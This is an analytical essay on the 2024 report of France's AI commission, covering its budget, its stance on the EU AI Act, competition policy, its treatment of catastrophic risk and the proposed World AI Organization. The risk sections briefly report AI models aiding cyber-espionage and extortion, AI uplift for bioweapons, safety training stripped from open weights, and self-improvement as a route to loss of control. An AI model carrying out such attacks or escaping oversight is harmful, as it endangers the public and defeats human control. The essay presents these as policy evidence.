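# Global AI governance and risk in the 2024 report of France's AI commission, co-chaired by Philippe Aghion

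## The commission, its report and its position on the EU AI Act

In September 2023 the French government set up the French Artificial Intelligence Commission (Commission de l'intelligence artificielle), a group of experts, to "help put France at the forefront of the AI revolution". Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot chaired it. Aghion, an economist at the Collège de France, studies how innovation produces growth and shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. Bouverot chaired the board of the École normale supérieure and later served as the French president's envoy for the Paris AI summit of February 2025. On 13 March 2024 they gave President Emmanuel Macron the commission's report, *AI: Our Ambition for France*. Most of it is about money, skills, data and computing power. A smaller part is about governance: who should check AI systems, how France should apply the European Union's AI law, and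 which international institutions are missing.

The French commission had fifteen members, including the chairs, and the largest group came from business. Arthur Mensch ran Mistral AI, the French developer of language models. Yann LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, Joëlle Barral directed research at Google DeepMind, Bernard Charlès headed the software company Dassault Systèmes, Luc Julia was chief scientist at Renault, and Nozha Boujemaa worked on responsible AI at IKEA. Cédric O, a former digital minister, was by then a consultant and a shareholder in Mistral. Alexandra Bensamoun was a law professor, and Isabelle Ryl and Gaël Varoquaux worked at the national computing institute Inria. Franca Salis-Madinier was an official of the CFDT trade union, and Martin Tisné came from the philanthropic organisation Luminate. Gilles Babinet co-chaired the Conseil national du numérique, which advises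 the government on digital policy. Critics later accused several members of conflicts of interest.

The commission's members all sat in a personal capacity. Bouverot told a hearing of the French parliament's office for science and technology that they met on Fridays at the Collège de France (OPECST, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot*, 2024). Over about six months they held 23 plenary sessions, heard some 600 experts and stakeholders, and took contributions from 7,000 people through Agora, a government consultation app. The members gave the report their "general approval", and the commission described the result as a majority consensus. Individual statements in the report therefore do not necessarily reflect the views of Aghion or any other member.

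The 25 recommendations would cost about €5 billion a year for five years, which the French commission put at 0.3% of public spending. Its closing table prices each one. These are the governance items, with the two most expensive recommendations for scale:

| Recommendation | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| 13: a European semiconductor industry for AI | €7,700 million |
| 9: digital tools and AI in public services | €5,500 million |
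| 22: diplomacy to found a global governance of AI | €300 million |
| 24: public and private evaluation of AI systems | €15 million |
| 23: a national governance ecosystem | €5 million |
| 17: transparency duties under the EU AI Act | nothing |
| 25: preventing market concentration | nothing |
| Whole plan | about €27,000 million |

Recommendations 22 to 24 would cost €320 million, a little over 1% of the plan, and nearly all of it would go to diplomacy. Governing and evaluating AI inside France gets €20 million over five years. This small budget doesn't prove that the work is a low priority, since rules cost a state far less than chip factories do. But testing advanced AI takes scarce staff and a lot of computing power, and €3 million a year buys little of either. By comparison, Britain had committed £100 million to its Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023.

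### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, lists four levels of risk, each with different rules. The Act bans practices at the highest level, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second level, high risk, includes software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, as well as safety components in infrastructure or in robot-assisted surgery. Limited-risk systems are subject to transparency rules, so that people know when they are dealing with a machine. Most AI falls into the lowest level, which is largely free of new duties.

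The Act's heaviest compliance requirements apply to high-risk systems. Before a company can sell one, it must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements for data quality, documentation, human oversight, robustness and other matters. In many cases the company does the assessment itself, but in others an outside auditor, known as a notified body, must do it. The Act states its requirements in general terms, and two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, translate them into technical specifications called harmonised standards. A company that follows these standards is legally presumed to comply. Without them, it has to work out for itself what counts as a "robust" recruitment tool, for example, and the supervisor may disagree.

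General-purpose AI models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, fit this scheme badly because they have no single use to grade. The Act therefore sets separate duties for their developers, who must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as carrying "systemic risk", must also test for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these duties, and national authorities supervise most of the rest.

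### What France wanted from the negotiations

France opposed the duties for general-purpose models. The European Commission's 2021 proposal dealt with uses of AI, and the European Parliament added rules for what were then called foundation models after the release of ChatGPT. In November 2023, with the talks near their end, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish a description of each model's capabilities and limits, and would face no sanctions at first. The law would regulate how people used the models. Mensch, then a member of the French commission, similarly argued in public for regulating products rather than the underlying technology.

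France lost most of this argument. The December 2023 deal kept binding duties for all general-purpose models, with lighter ones for open-source models not classed as posing systemic risk. Within days, Macron complained that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented, but the French government accepted the text in February 2024. The European Parliament passed it on 13 March, the day Macron received the report.

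The French commission gave France's position on the EU AI Act one sentence, in a box about France's claim to host a world AI body. It wrote that France had sought to reconcile "the two imperatives of protection and innovation". This is accurate but leaves out that France had tried to spare model developers any enforceable duty, at least to begin with.

### Early, light and sector by sector

By March 2024 the Act's existence was no longer in dispute, and the French commission wrote about how to apply it. It argued that France and Europe had regulated the previous wave of digital technology too late, but that excessive or poorly calibrated intervention could do disproportionate harm to innovation. It advised beginning preparations at once and keeping the compliance burden low.

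The French commission wanted to keep compliance light through engineering more than through exemptions. Developers already use software that automatically documents their systems and measures performance and bias. If the standards fit those tools, a small company can produce most of its compliance file in the course of ordinary work instead of writing it by hand. The commission wanted the people drafting the standards to start from how developers build systems, and to expect to revise the standards, as happens in cybersecurity. Some methods were not ready to standardise. Companies were already using red teaming, in which independent testers attack a system to find its faults, but there was no agreement on what a thorough exercise involves.

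This programme was practical, but the French commission thought standards involved values as well as technical matters. Defining an unbiased recruitment system, for example, requires deciding what fairness means in practice, and the commission argued that companies alone should not make such decisions. It wanted standards harmonised worldwide, and it wanted EU members to apply the Act in the same way so that none could attract business through lax enforcement.

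The commission firmly opposed having a single national regulator supervise AI. It argued that concentrating the work in one body, "like a French 'AI Safety Office'", would make the system less resilient and leave the existing sector authorities ignorant of a technology that was entering all their fields. It gave the example of an X-ray machine that contains AI, which is first of all a medical device and has to be as safe as any other X-ray machine. The commission's view was that the authority that knows medical devices should check it, with help from technical staff shared by all the authorities.

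The argument is convincing for X-ray machines but weaker for general-purpose models, which belong to no sector. The Act puts the European Commission in charge of supervising those models, so France didn't strictly need a national regulator for them. It did need people who could evaluate them, and the French commission called elsewhere in the report for a national capacity to assess the most advanced systems. To build that capacity, Recommendation 24 proposed audit capacity independent of the companies that sell AI, training for the notified bodies, and more use of voluntary certification, which the standards body Afnor and the national testing laboratory LNE already offered.

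The French commission also wanted the Act enforced on training data, again as simply as possible. EU copyright law lets AI developers mine published works unless the owner opts out, but owners can't tell whether developers respected their opt-out if they can't find out what a model was trained on. It therefore asked for standards on what developers publish about their models and on how opt-outs work. At the hearing, Bouverot conceded that developers might still evade the rules, and proposed a platform where rights holders could negotiate with AI companies, collectively if necessary.

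The plainest statement of the commission's position came at that hearing, on 26 March 2024. Alexandre Sabatou, a member of the National Assembly, asked whether the Act would constrain France, given how much the chairs talked about simplification. According to OPECST's record, Bouverot replied that the Act had been adopted and that the task now was to make its application as relevant and as simple as possible. She said this would take technical understanding, conversations with researchers and companies, and good independent public research to support the regulators. She did not defend or criticise the Act itself. Senator Sylvie Vermeillet had also asked what legal framework would apply to open-source AI under the Act, but neither chair answered her question.

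Aghion said nothing about the Act that day, but his remarks on health data showed a general preference for checks after the fact, which he saw as the logic of EU data protection law. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, still demanded prior authorisations, and he wanted it to move towards later checks for medical research. Conformity assessment under the AI Act takes place before sale, so it is the kind of check he wanted the CNIL to use less. That may help to explain why the chairs' acceptance of the Act sounded dutiful.

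### Competition, where the French commission wanted more law

The French commission was openly concerned about market power. It reported that one American company held 80% of the world market for designing graphics processors, the chips that train AI models. Three others, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, had taken 80% of the growth in French spending on public cloud services in 2021. The leading independent model developers already depended on these three firms for money: OpenAI on Microsoft, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. None of these investors formally controlled the developer it funded, but the commission thought the funding might still amount to control. It also worried that, further down the supply chain, companies that dominate the market for one product might bundle their AI with it.

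The EU's existing Digital Markets Act stops large platforms in a "gatekeeper" position from shutting out rivals and makes them declare every acquisition, however small. The French commission thought the law useful but too narrow, because it was written for platforms that stand between businesses and their users, such as search engines and app stores. It can cover a chatbot that works like a platform, but it does much less to constrain a chip designer or a cloud company that finances a model developer. In Recommendation 25, the French commission asked for rules to fill this gap. It also wanted competition authorities to assess what share of the market a company could hold in the future and who might still enter, rather than the company's current share.

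Aghion made this case in person at the hearing. It follows from his life's work on growth, which holds that new firms displace old ones by innovating, and that growth slows when the old firms learn to keep new ones out. He cited the United States as a precedent, telling OPECST that information technology raised American growth in the late 1990s, but that a few giants then grew large enough to discourage innovative entrants, and stagnation followed. Judging by earlier technological revolutions, AI might add about one percentage point a year to growth for ten years, but the lack of competition in data and computing power could reduce that gain. He wanted the Digital Markets Act extended to the whole AI value chain. He also counted open-source AI as a competition measure, because newcomers can build on a free model instead of training their own.

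Other economists dispute how much of the American slowdown after the 1990s came from market concentration, so the historical lesson is less certain than Aghion suggested. The point about entry doesn't depend on that lesson. If three companies supply most of the computing power, they can influence which developers get to compete, and no conformity assessment addresses that. For someone worried mainly about concentrated power, competition law matters most, followed by the AI Act.

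### The position in practice, 2025 and 2026

On 31 January 2025, the French government created INESIA, a national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, by linking four existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, Inria, LNE, and PEReN, a government team of experts on digital platforms. INESIA studies and tests AI systems but has no power to regulate them. Its design closely follows recommendation 24 and avoids a single "AI Safety Office".

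France's choice of supervisors also followed the commission's design on almost every point, but it came late. In September 2025 the government published a scheme that divided responsibility for the Act among existing authorities, with the CNIL, the media regulator Arcom and the financial supervisors each covering its own field. The consumer protection directorate, the DGCCRF, would coordinate them, and ANSSI and PEReN would provide technical expertise to all. The EU's deadline for naming authorities had passed on 2 August, and the scheme still needed a vote in parliament.

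The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI, as the National Law Review reported that month. Duties for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, which were due in August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. A main reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards weren't ready. The French commission had called the 2026 target for the standards ambitious and had warned that without them many markets could stay closed to AI.

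The French commission read the timetable correctly, but it had asked France to get ahead of the Act, not for the Act to be delayed. The delay also undercuts its hopes for an auditing industry. It expected demand for audits to come partly from sellers who wanted to stand out and partly from legal duties, which have now moved back by a year or more. The Omnibus also tightened the law by adding a ninth banned practice, covering "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The European Commission lists the ban as taking effect in December 2026.

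The AI Act kept the rules that France had opposed in 2023, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Independent experts drew up a code of practice to help developers meet these duties, and the European Commission endorsed it as a way to demonstrate compliance, according to its page *What the EU does*. France had wanted a code instead of binding duties but ended up with both. Mensch's Mistral signed the code, while Meta, where LeCun still worked, refused. Since 2 August 2026, according to the same page, certain AI-generated content has also had to carry visible labels and machine-readable marks, a technique Bouverot had mentioned to parliament as one answer to deepfakes.

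Aghion's own statements since 2024 have been mostly about competition and industrial policy. On the day his Nobel was announced in October 2025, he told reporters that Europe had turned against industrial policy in the name of competition and had to reconcile the two in fields such as defence, climate, AI and biotechnology. He had said much the same at the hearing, where he cited as models the American agencies DARPA and BARDA, which use public money to draw private investment into defence technology and vaccines. *Europe must embrace AI's 'creative destruction', Nobel economist says* (Euronews, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he urged the EU to encourage new players in the AI market, ease its restrictions on state aid and strengthen protection for workers displaced by AI.

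The emphasis on new entrants and help for workers comes directly from the 2024 programme. The call to relax state aid rules goes further than what Aghion told parliament, where he said that competition policy often blocks aid to particular sectors and that the two policies should work together. It is also hard to reconcile with his own theory. Governments tend to give aid to companies they already know, and the richest governments can give the most, so looser rules might protect the incumbents he wants challenged. His answer in 2024 was that public investment should preserve competition and open source, but the EU would find that condition hard to enforce.

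Aghion also sat on the council of senior experts for *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), alongside Margrethe Vestager, the EU's former competition commissioner. The economist Monika Schnitzer convened the project, and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center edited the strategy. It aims to raise Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity from about 5% to 15% by 2030, Stanciuc (2026) reported for The Next Web. In 2024, the French commission had believed that the American lead in models could be overcome. The 2026 strategy gives more attention to guaranteeing access to foreign frontier models, because building a European one would cost so much. It also opens with threats that include AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems. Council members reviewed drafts and gave advice, but the document states that being listed as a contributor does not imply endorsing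 all of it, so its positions cannot be attributed to Aghion personally.

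## Safety and catastrophic risk in the report, and its critics

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission dealt with the dangers of AI mainly in section 1.2 of its report, a short chapter titled "Should we be afraid of AI?" The commission answered no, but added that "as with any tool, we must be vigilant". It wrote the chapter for a worried public, citing a 2023 Ipsos survey in which 68% of French respondents wanted a pause in the development of AI, as did 79% in China and 74% in the United States.

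The commission answered this worry with historical examples. People once feared that the speed of trains would blind passengers. This fear was unfounded, but railways did cause serious accidents, and public authorities had to respond. In 1900 people feared being electrocuted in the street. The commission concluded that every major technology arouses imaginary fears along with real ones, and that governments should respond to the real ones in proportion, without giving up the benefits. It added that AI would be built into many different tools rather than being a single thing to fear, and that a medical tool needs different precautions from one that places advertisements.

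The commission then sorted the risks into three classes. Risks of imperfection arise because many AI systems work with probabilities and so make mistakes, as when ChatGPT gave an American lawyer court cases that did not exist. The commission expected technical progress to remove some of these faults, and wanted careful supervision in sensitive fields such as healthcare and policing. Risks of malicious use come from people who use a working system to do harm, and the commission thought them manageable. Systemic risks affect society as a whole (the AI Act uses the same phrase for a narrower legal class of models). The commission expected some occupations to change or disappear, and worried about a few countries, companies and individuals controlling the most advanced systems.

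This third class ends with existential risk, the risk to humanity's survival. The French commission wrote that no AI could yet surpass humans in all tasks, let alone threaten humanity. It considered such prospects hypothetical and said they might never materialise, so they could not be "the alpha and omega of our approach to AI", though they did call for vigilance. It said France therefore needed the capacity to evaluate the most advanced systems and the governance to respond to new risks.

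This conclusion is more careful than the chapter's breezy opening, but its reasoning has gaps. Hardly anyone had asked for AI policy to be only about extinction, so rejecting that demand doesn't settle how much weight the risk should get. The commission also set the bar for danger too high. A system doesn't have to beat humans at everything to cause a catastrophe, and great skill at hacking or virology might be enough. Engineers could learn from each railway accident because it was local, but people who warn of extinction fear an accident that would leave nobody to learn from it.

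Critics argue that AI is an exceptional case because developers do not write a modern system's goals line by line. Training shapes its behaviour, and nobody has a reliable way to check what a system more capable than its makers would pursue. A defender of the commission could correctly reply that critics of every new technology have thought their case exceptional, but that is a reason to examine the argument, which the chapter doesn't do.

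In section 1.12, on whether to prepare for an AI smarter than humans, the commission expected machines to surpass people in many areas, but gradually. Gradual progress would give governments some warning, though how much depends on its speed. METR, an American non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reported in March 2025 that the length of the software tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, agents could handle tasks about three times as long at each annual review of a government's strategy. The commission partly anticipated this problem and recommended two reviews a year if innovation stayed very fast.

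The report also reassures readers about "today's AI" while basing its economic case on the AI of the next ten years, which might double France's annual growth and, by speeding up research, permanently raise the growth rate. According to OPECST's record, Aghion told the parliamentary hearing in March 2024 that AI could improve itself, and he counted this among the reasons for hope. Many safety researchers consider self-improvement one of the main ways people could lose control of AI. If self-improvement is plausible enough to support a growth forecast, the risk assessment should cover it too.

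### Biological weapons

One of the commission's two factual claims about misuse was that generative AI did not appear to make physical, chemical or biological weapons easier to produce than an online search does. The report's footnote for this claim cites a red-team study by Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest, published in January 2024 by RAND, an American research institute.

Mouton and colleagues asked small teams to play malicious groups planning a large biological attack. The main comparison had twelve teams of three people, divided among four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while the other two each had the internet and one of two language models. Each participant could spend up to 80 hours on the task over seven weeks. Experts graded the plans for biological and operational feasibility and found serious flaws in all of them. There was no statistically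 significant difference between the grades of teams with and without a model.

The study supports a narrower claim than the commission's. It covered planning, while the commission wrote about production, and it did not cover chemical or physical weapons. Only four teams worked without a model, so it could have missed a small or moderate effect. The researchers also warned that they had not measured how far the models fell short, and that the result could change as the models improved. Still, OpenAI found a similar result in January 2024 when it tested 100 biologists and biology students. GPT-4 gave them at most a mild advantage, too small to be statistically significant. For biology, the commission's sentence was a reasonable description of the models of early 2024.

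Earlier assessments of the biological risk from AI soon became outdated. In April 2025 researchers at SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. Expert virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. The next month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, saying it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help. In a small trial, people using the model had scored about two and a half times as high at planning to acquire a biological weapon as people with only the internet. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July. RAND itself published a paper that year, by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, arguing that current models already increased the risk and that earlier assessments had relied too heavily on the idea that laboratory skill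 can't be put into words.

The best evidence on the other side came in February 2026, from the research group Active Site. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Half could use the leading models of mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core sequence. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual steps, but the difference could have been due to chance. So the commission's claim held up better for novices doing physical work than for planning and troubleshooting. This is limited reassurance, because a malicious group may include trained people, and the models in the trial were well behind the best of late 2026.

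### Cyberattacks

The second claim was that nothing suggested AI would "permanently change the balance of power" between cybercriminals and defenders, provided the defenders adopted the technology too. The commission compared AI to the car, which robbers took up for getaways a century ago and the police adopted as well.

There was contrary evidence at the time. In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude Code tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November, it described an espionage campaign against about thirty targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few decisions, and the attackers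 got into a small number of the targets.

AI also helped defenders find and repair software flaws. In August 2025, in the final of a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting serious flaws. It gave the model to selected companies and software maintainers first, so that they could fix flaws.

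None of this refutes the commission's claim, which is hard to refute because "permanently" allows for any number of bad years. The claim also depends mostly on its proviso about defenders, which is its weak point. A large software company can use AI to find and repair a flaw within days, but a hospital or a town hall may take months to install the repair. In the meantime, attackers can use AI to work out from the published repair how to break into systems that don't yet have it. The British centre warned in May 2025 of a growing divide between organisations that keep pace and those that don't. The Anthropic release also shows how much the balance can depend on one company's decision about who gets a model first.

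### The case for open models

The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run and modify it. The French commission wanted to support open development, both for competition and for safety. It argued that AI systems can become safer when more people can inspect and improve them, and that openness helps people build countermeasures against malicious uses. It also expected openness to win public trust. The commission reported that it had also debated the concern that openness gives people with bad intentions easy access to increasingly powerful models.

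Both sides of the debate over open-weight models have good evidence. Much independent research into how models work depends on open weights, because closed developers rarely let outsiders examine their models' internals. In February 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues reviewed the research on misuse and found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added beyond that of existing technology such as search engines. But a developer can't withdraw published weights, and users can remove the safeguards. In 2023 researchers stripped the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

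The later evidence on biology makes the commission's case for openness harder to defend. Anthropic and OpenAI responded to their results by monitoring use and blocking dangerous requests. Developers can't do that for a model running on someone else's computer, and open models have tended to match the best closed ones within months. One partial remedy is to filter dangerous biology out of the training data. EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute showed in August 2025 that this made a model much harder to retrain for harm, with little loss of other abilities. Supporting open models only up to some tested level of danger would fit the commission's call for evaluation, but the report's summary of the case for openness sets no such limit.

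### The counter-report

Volunteers of Pause IA, a French group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, answered the report with their own, *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("AI: our fears for France"), which fourteen experts reviewed. The volunteers accused the commission of ignoring scientists' warnings and failing to anticipate progress in AI. They also objected that none of its members was a safety researcher, while several came from an industry with interests at stake.

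The critics' most precise finding was that a footnote in section 1.2 cites the wrong document. The section opens with a declaration from the spring of 2023 that put the risk of human extinction from AI on a par with pandemics and nuclear conflict. This was the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. The footnote cites "Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter that another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, had published in March. The letter called for laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The May statement, whose signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, did not call for a pause. The commission also gave the statement's number of signatories as 60, when more than 350 people had signed at the launch.

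The slip doesn't damage the commission's argument, but it suggests that the commission hadn't followed the debate closely, since the two texts made different demands and attracted different people. A safety researcher on the panel would probably have caught the mistake. Confusing the texts also hides the awkward fact that leading developers had endorsed the warning about extinction.

The volunteers exaggerated when they charged that the report never mentions safety. Its chart of eighteen risks includes biosecurity, "systemic accident" and "critical emergent behavior", meaning dangerous abilities or conduct that nobody intended a system to develop. The commission also discussed red teaming and wanted France to be able to test the most advanced models. A fairer complaint is that the commission named the gravest risks with little further discussion. In Section 1.2, it never explains what critical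 emergent behavior would look like or what the state should do on finding it.

The charge that the commission ignored AI progress is also only half right. The commission predicted "further rapid and far-reaching advances", including better reasoning, and asked for continuing work to anticipate their effects. It admitted that it could not foresee the future and that some of its proposals would prove wrong. But it did not examine how the risks in its chart would change if those advances came.

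Concern about advanced AI extended beyond campaigners. Two months before the report, the Institut Montaigne think tank's *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024) had called for a French AI authority, similar to the central body that the commission rejected. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a Paris organisation that teaches AI safety and works on its governance, has since challenged the idea that France should race. In an OpinionWay poll that it commissioned and published in *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA*, only 8% of respondents wanted AI development in France and Europe to go faster, while 42% wanted to slow it sharply or pause it. When asked what should guide AI, 62% chose safety, rights and ethics, and 21% chose performance and innovation. The 42% can't be compared with the 68% of 2023 to show a trend, because the questions differed. But the poll does suggest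 that the fears the commission hoped to calm have lasted, and that they concern the speed of development itself.

### Members and their interests

The facts behind the conflict-of-interest charge are undisputed. Mensch ran Mistral and Cédric O held shares in it, while LeCun worked for Meta and Barral for Google DeepMind. The commission recommended supporting open models, which Mistral and Meta both published. O had also helped organise an open letter in June 2023 in which more than 150 business leaders criticised the draft AI Act. LeCun had publicly called the fear of AI taking over the world preposterous.

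In its defence, the French commission wrote that members served in a personal capacity, that their discussions were open and adversarial, and that they reached their conclusions independently of the executive and the legislature. Independence from government doesn't address the critics' complaint, which was about companies, and members serving in a personal capacity can still own shares. Adversarial discussion tests only the positions that members hold, and the commission's breakdown of its expertise has headings for competitiveness, research, ethics, public services and international affairs, but none for safety. The commission did hear many outside experts, but consulting an expert is different from having a member who can object to a draft.

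On the other hand, the commission made proposals that these companies would not have written for themselves. It wanted tougher competition law for the cloud business, in which Google is one of three dominant firms, and it wanted model developers, including Mistral, to disclose more about their training data. Industry members may have shaped the report more by sincerely agreeing that extinction was a distraction than by pressing for favours. Aghion did not need their influence to reach his own emphasis, since the two fears he named at the hearing, mass job losses and the concentration of wealth and power, come from the economics of growth.

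The chairs also defended the report as balanced. Aghion told OPECST that AI should inspire neither excessive pessimism nor excessive optimism, and Bouverot spoke of "reasoned optimism". But Aghion meant pessimism about mass unemployment and optimism that growth would accelerate automatically. His middle position is sensible on economics but does not address biological weapons or loss of control. Bouverot came closer to addressing these risks when she told the hearing that governments had noticed the risks of social media too late and should not repeat the mistake. But she had just described AI's risks as societal and environmental in particular.

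The report's approach to catastrophic risk can fairly be called "innovation-first", but not "innovation-only". The commission gave about three pages to fears about AI and put the burden of proof on those who warned of catastrophe. Yet it proposed only €15 million over five years for evaluation that could test those warnings, in a plan costing about €5 billion a year. It was more willing to act early on concentrated power, calling for new law before the harm was certain because dominant companies would be hard to dislodge later. The same reasoning applies at least as well to a published model that can't be recalled.

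## The proposed World AI Organization, fund and "1% AI"

The French commission was more willing to support binding rules internationally than in France. It advised France to apply the EU AI Act lightly and through existing authorities, but proposed a treaty creating a World AI Organization that could set binding standards. In Recommendation 22, the commission asked France to lead the diplomacy. Bouverot presented the idea at the March 2024 parliamentary hearing, where Aghion did not discuss its design.

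The French Artificial Intelligence Commission counted at least fifty international initiatives on AI, most of them involving France. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had published principles for AI in 2019. The G7 had issued joint declarations through its Hiroshima process. France and Canada had launched the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, which had grown to 29 members. The commission complained that these initiatives produced analysis, declarations and recommendations that nobody had to follow, and that they were so scattered that no single body had the resources or legitimacy to govern AI worldwide.

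That was fair in March 2024, but the commission's list left out the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg, which was then finishing a treaty on AI. The Council adopted the treaty that May, and the United States, Britain and the European Union soon signed it. It was the first binding treaty on the subject, though not a very demanding one. In *ChatGPT, et après ?*, a report for the French parliament's science office, Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin (2024) noted critics' complaint that the treaty's obligations on private companies are optional in practice.

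### Why the French commission wanted a new kind of body

The French commission thought states were essential to the World AI Organization, because only they can conclude treaties and apply them on their territory. A body of only companies, charities and researchers would therefore be largely ineffective. But the commission also thought a body of states alone would be incomplete, because large private companies do much of the research and spread the technology around the world, and civil society contributes too, for instance through open-source software.

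The commission also rejected aviation's model, in which states and industry each have their own body. States set the rules for international flight through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, and airlines agree on common industry standards through their association, IATA. The commission objected that a few AI companies have too much influence for this to work. It didn't elaborate, but it was presumably concerned that those companies could write the standards to suit themselves. No single airline can do that in IATA, which has around 350 members, but a similar association for the most advanced AI would have perhaps half a dozen major members.

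The commission concluded that AI governance had to be "of a new kind", but its solution has a precedent in the International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919. Each ILO member country has two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate. Governments therefore hold half the votes, the share the French commission proposed for states and interstate bodies. The ILO adopts its conventions by a two-thirds majority, and each convention binds only the countries that ratify it.

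### Missions, seats and money

The treaty would give the World AI Organization three missions. The organization would set binding standards for AI systems, including standards for auditing them. It would assess what is known about AI and its effects, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. It would also choose the direction of projects of worldwide interest, such as AI tools for the environmental transition, and a separate fund would pay for them.

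All the members would meet in a general assembly. States and interstate organisations would hold half the places, and individuals would hold the other half, divided into four colleges: research, private general-interest structures (presumably charities and foundations), companies, and "territories" (presumably local and regional authorities). The French commission did not fix the size of the colleges, but if they were equal, companies would hold one eighth of all places. In the report's summary, the commission also promises a role for citizens and trade unions, but neither has a college. Unions might count as general-interest structures, but it is unclear where ordinary citizens would sit.

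An executive of at most ten people would run the organisation and carry out its projects. States would pay half the costs, and the four colleges of non-state members would pay the other half. Universities, charities and town councils would struggle to pay their part, so companies could end up supplying close to half the money while holding an eighth of the votes.

The commission suggested handing the technical standards, especially those for audits, to a specialised body with a high degree of autonomy. Trusted people chosen by the states and the colleges would govern it, much like trustees, alongside technical professionals. This is a sensible safeguard because it makes the people who write the tests more independent of the companies that must pass them. The larger difficulty is that good tests are scarce, and auditors would need them even if a treaty made a safety standard binding. Sabatou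 and colleagues found that, of the 104 metrics in the OECD's catalogue for evaluating AI systems, 78 measure performance, one measures safety and none measures accountability.

In the World AI Organization, one assembly would oversee both the scientific assessments and the rules. In climate policy, by contrast, the IPCC assesses the research and countries negotiate their emissions under a separate treaty. Members of the World AI Organization who expected a standard to be costly would have a reason to soften the assessment that justified it. The commission separated the fund from the organisation to avoid this kind of conflict over money, but it did not apply the same reasoning to scientific evidence.

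### The fund and "1% AI"

The International Fund for Public Interest AI would have about €500 million a year for free and open AI services, independent research, and innovation in fields such as health and the environment. The French commission gave four reasons for keeping it separate from the World AI Organization. A body that both financed an open model and set its standards would have a conflict of interest. Choosing and monitoring projects takes financial expertise. The fund would rely on donations rather than the compulsory contributions that members would make to the organisation. A separate fund could also involve non-state actors more closely, by giving them seats on its board. This last reason is the weakest, since those actors would already hold half the seats in the organisation's assembly.

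The French budget for recommendation 22 was €300 million, or €60 million a year, and the commission did not break the figure down. Even if all of it went to the fund, with nothing for diplomacy or the organisation itself, France would supply only 12% of the €500 million needed each year. The commission didn't say who might provide the other €440 million.

The fund would also have been small compared with the industry's spending. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent more than $200 billion on capital investment in 2024, much of it on data centres. With €500 million a year, the fund could not have matched them in training the largest models, but it could have paid for things that companies tend to neglect, such as data in less common languages or independent tests.

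Under "1% AI", everyone who invests heavily in computing power would commit to offering 1% of it to developing countries. One percent can be a lot of computing power. According to Sabatou and colleagues, Elon Musk's xAI had a supercomputer with 100,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips in 2024, while the French public supercomputer Jean Zay was due to have 1,456 by the end of that year. One percent of xAI's machine would be 1,000 chips, about two-thirds as many as France was giving its own researchers.

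The commission did not say whether the 1% meant money, chips or hours of use. The choice matters because a thousand new chips running all day are worth far more than idle time on old ones. Nor did it say who would choose the users. The scheme also appears to rest on promises, and similar promises have a poor record. Since 1970 the United Nations has had a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, but only a handful meet it. Bouverot hinted at something firmer when she told OPECST that international governance might make it possible to seek a "societal contribution" from the big cloud companies. A compulsory levy would raise more than a pledge, but governments would have to agree to impose it.

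### Enforcement and the missing powers

The French commission called the standards binding without saying who would check compliance or what would happen to anyone who broke them. Its remark that states can apply treaties on their own territory suggests that each country would write the standards into national law and enforce them itself. Many treaties work this way, but the arrangement is weak when other countries can't detect breaches, and they can't see what a company trains in a private data centre. Common rules for audits would help, but auditors would also need a right of access. The commission proposed no AI equivalent of the agreements countries have signed to let International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors into nuclear sites.

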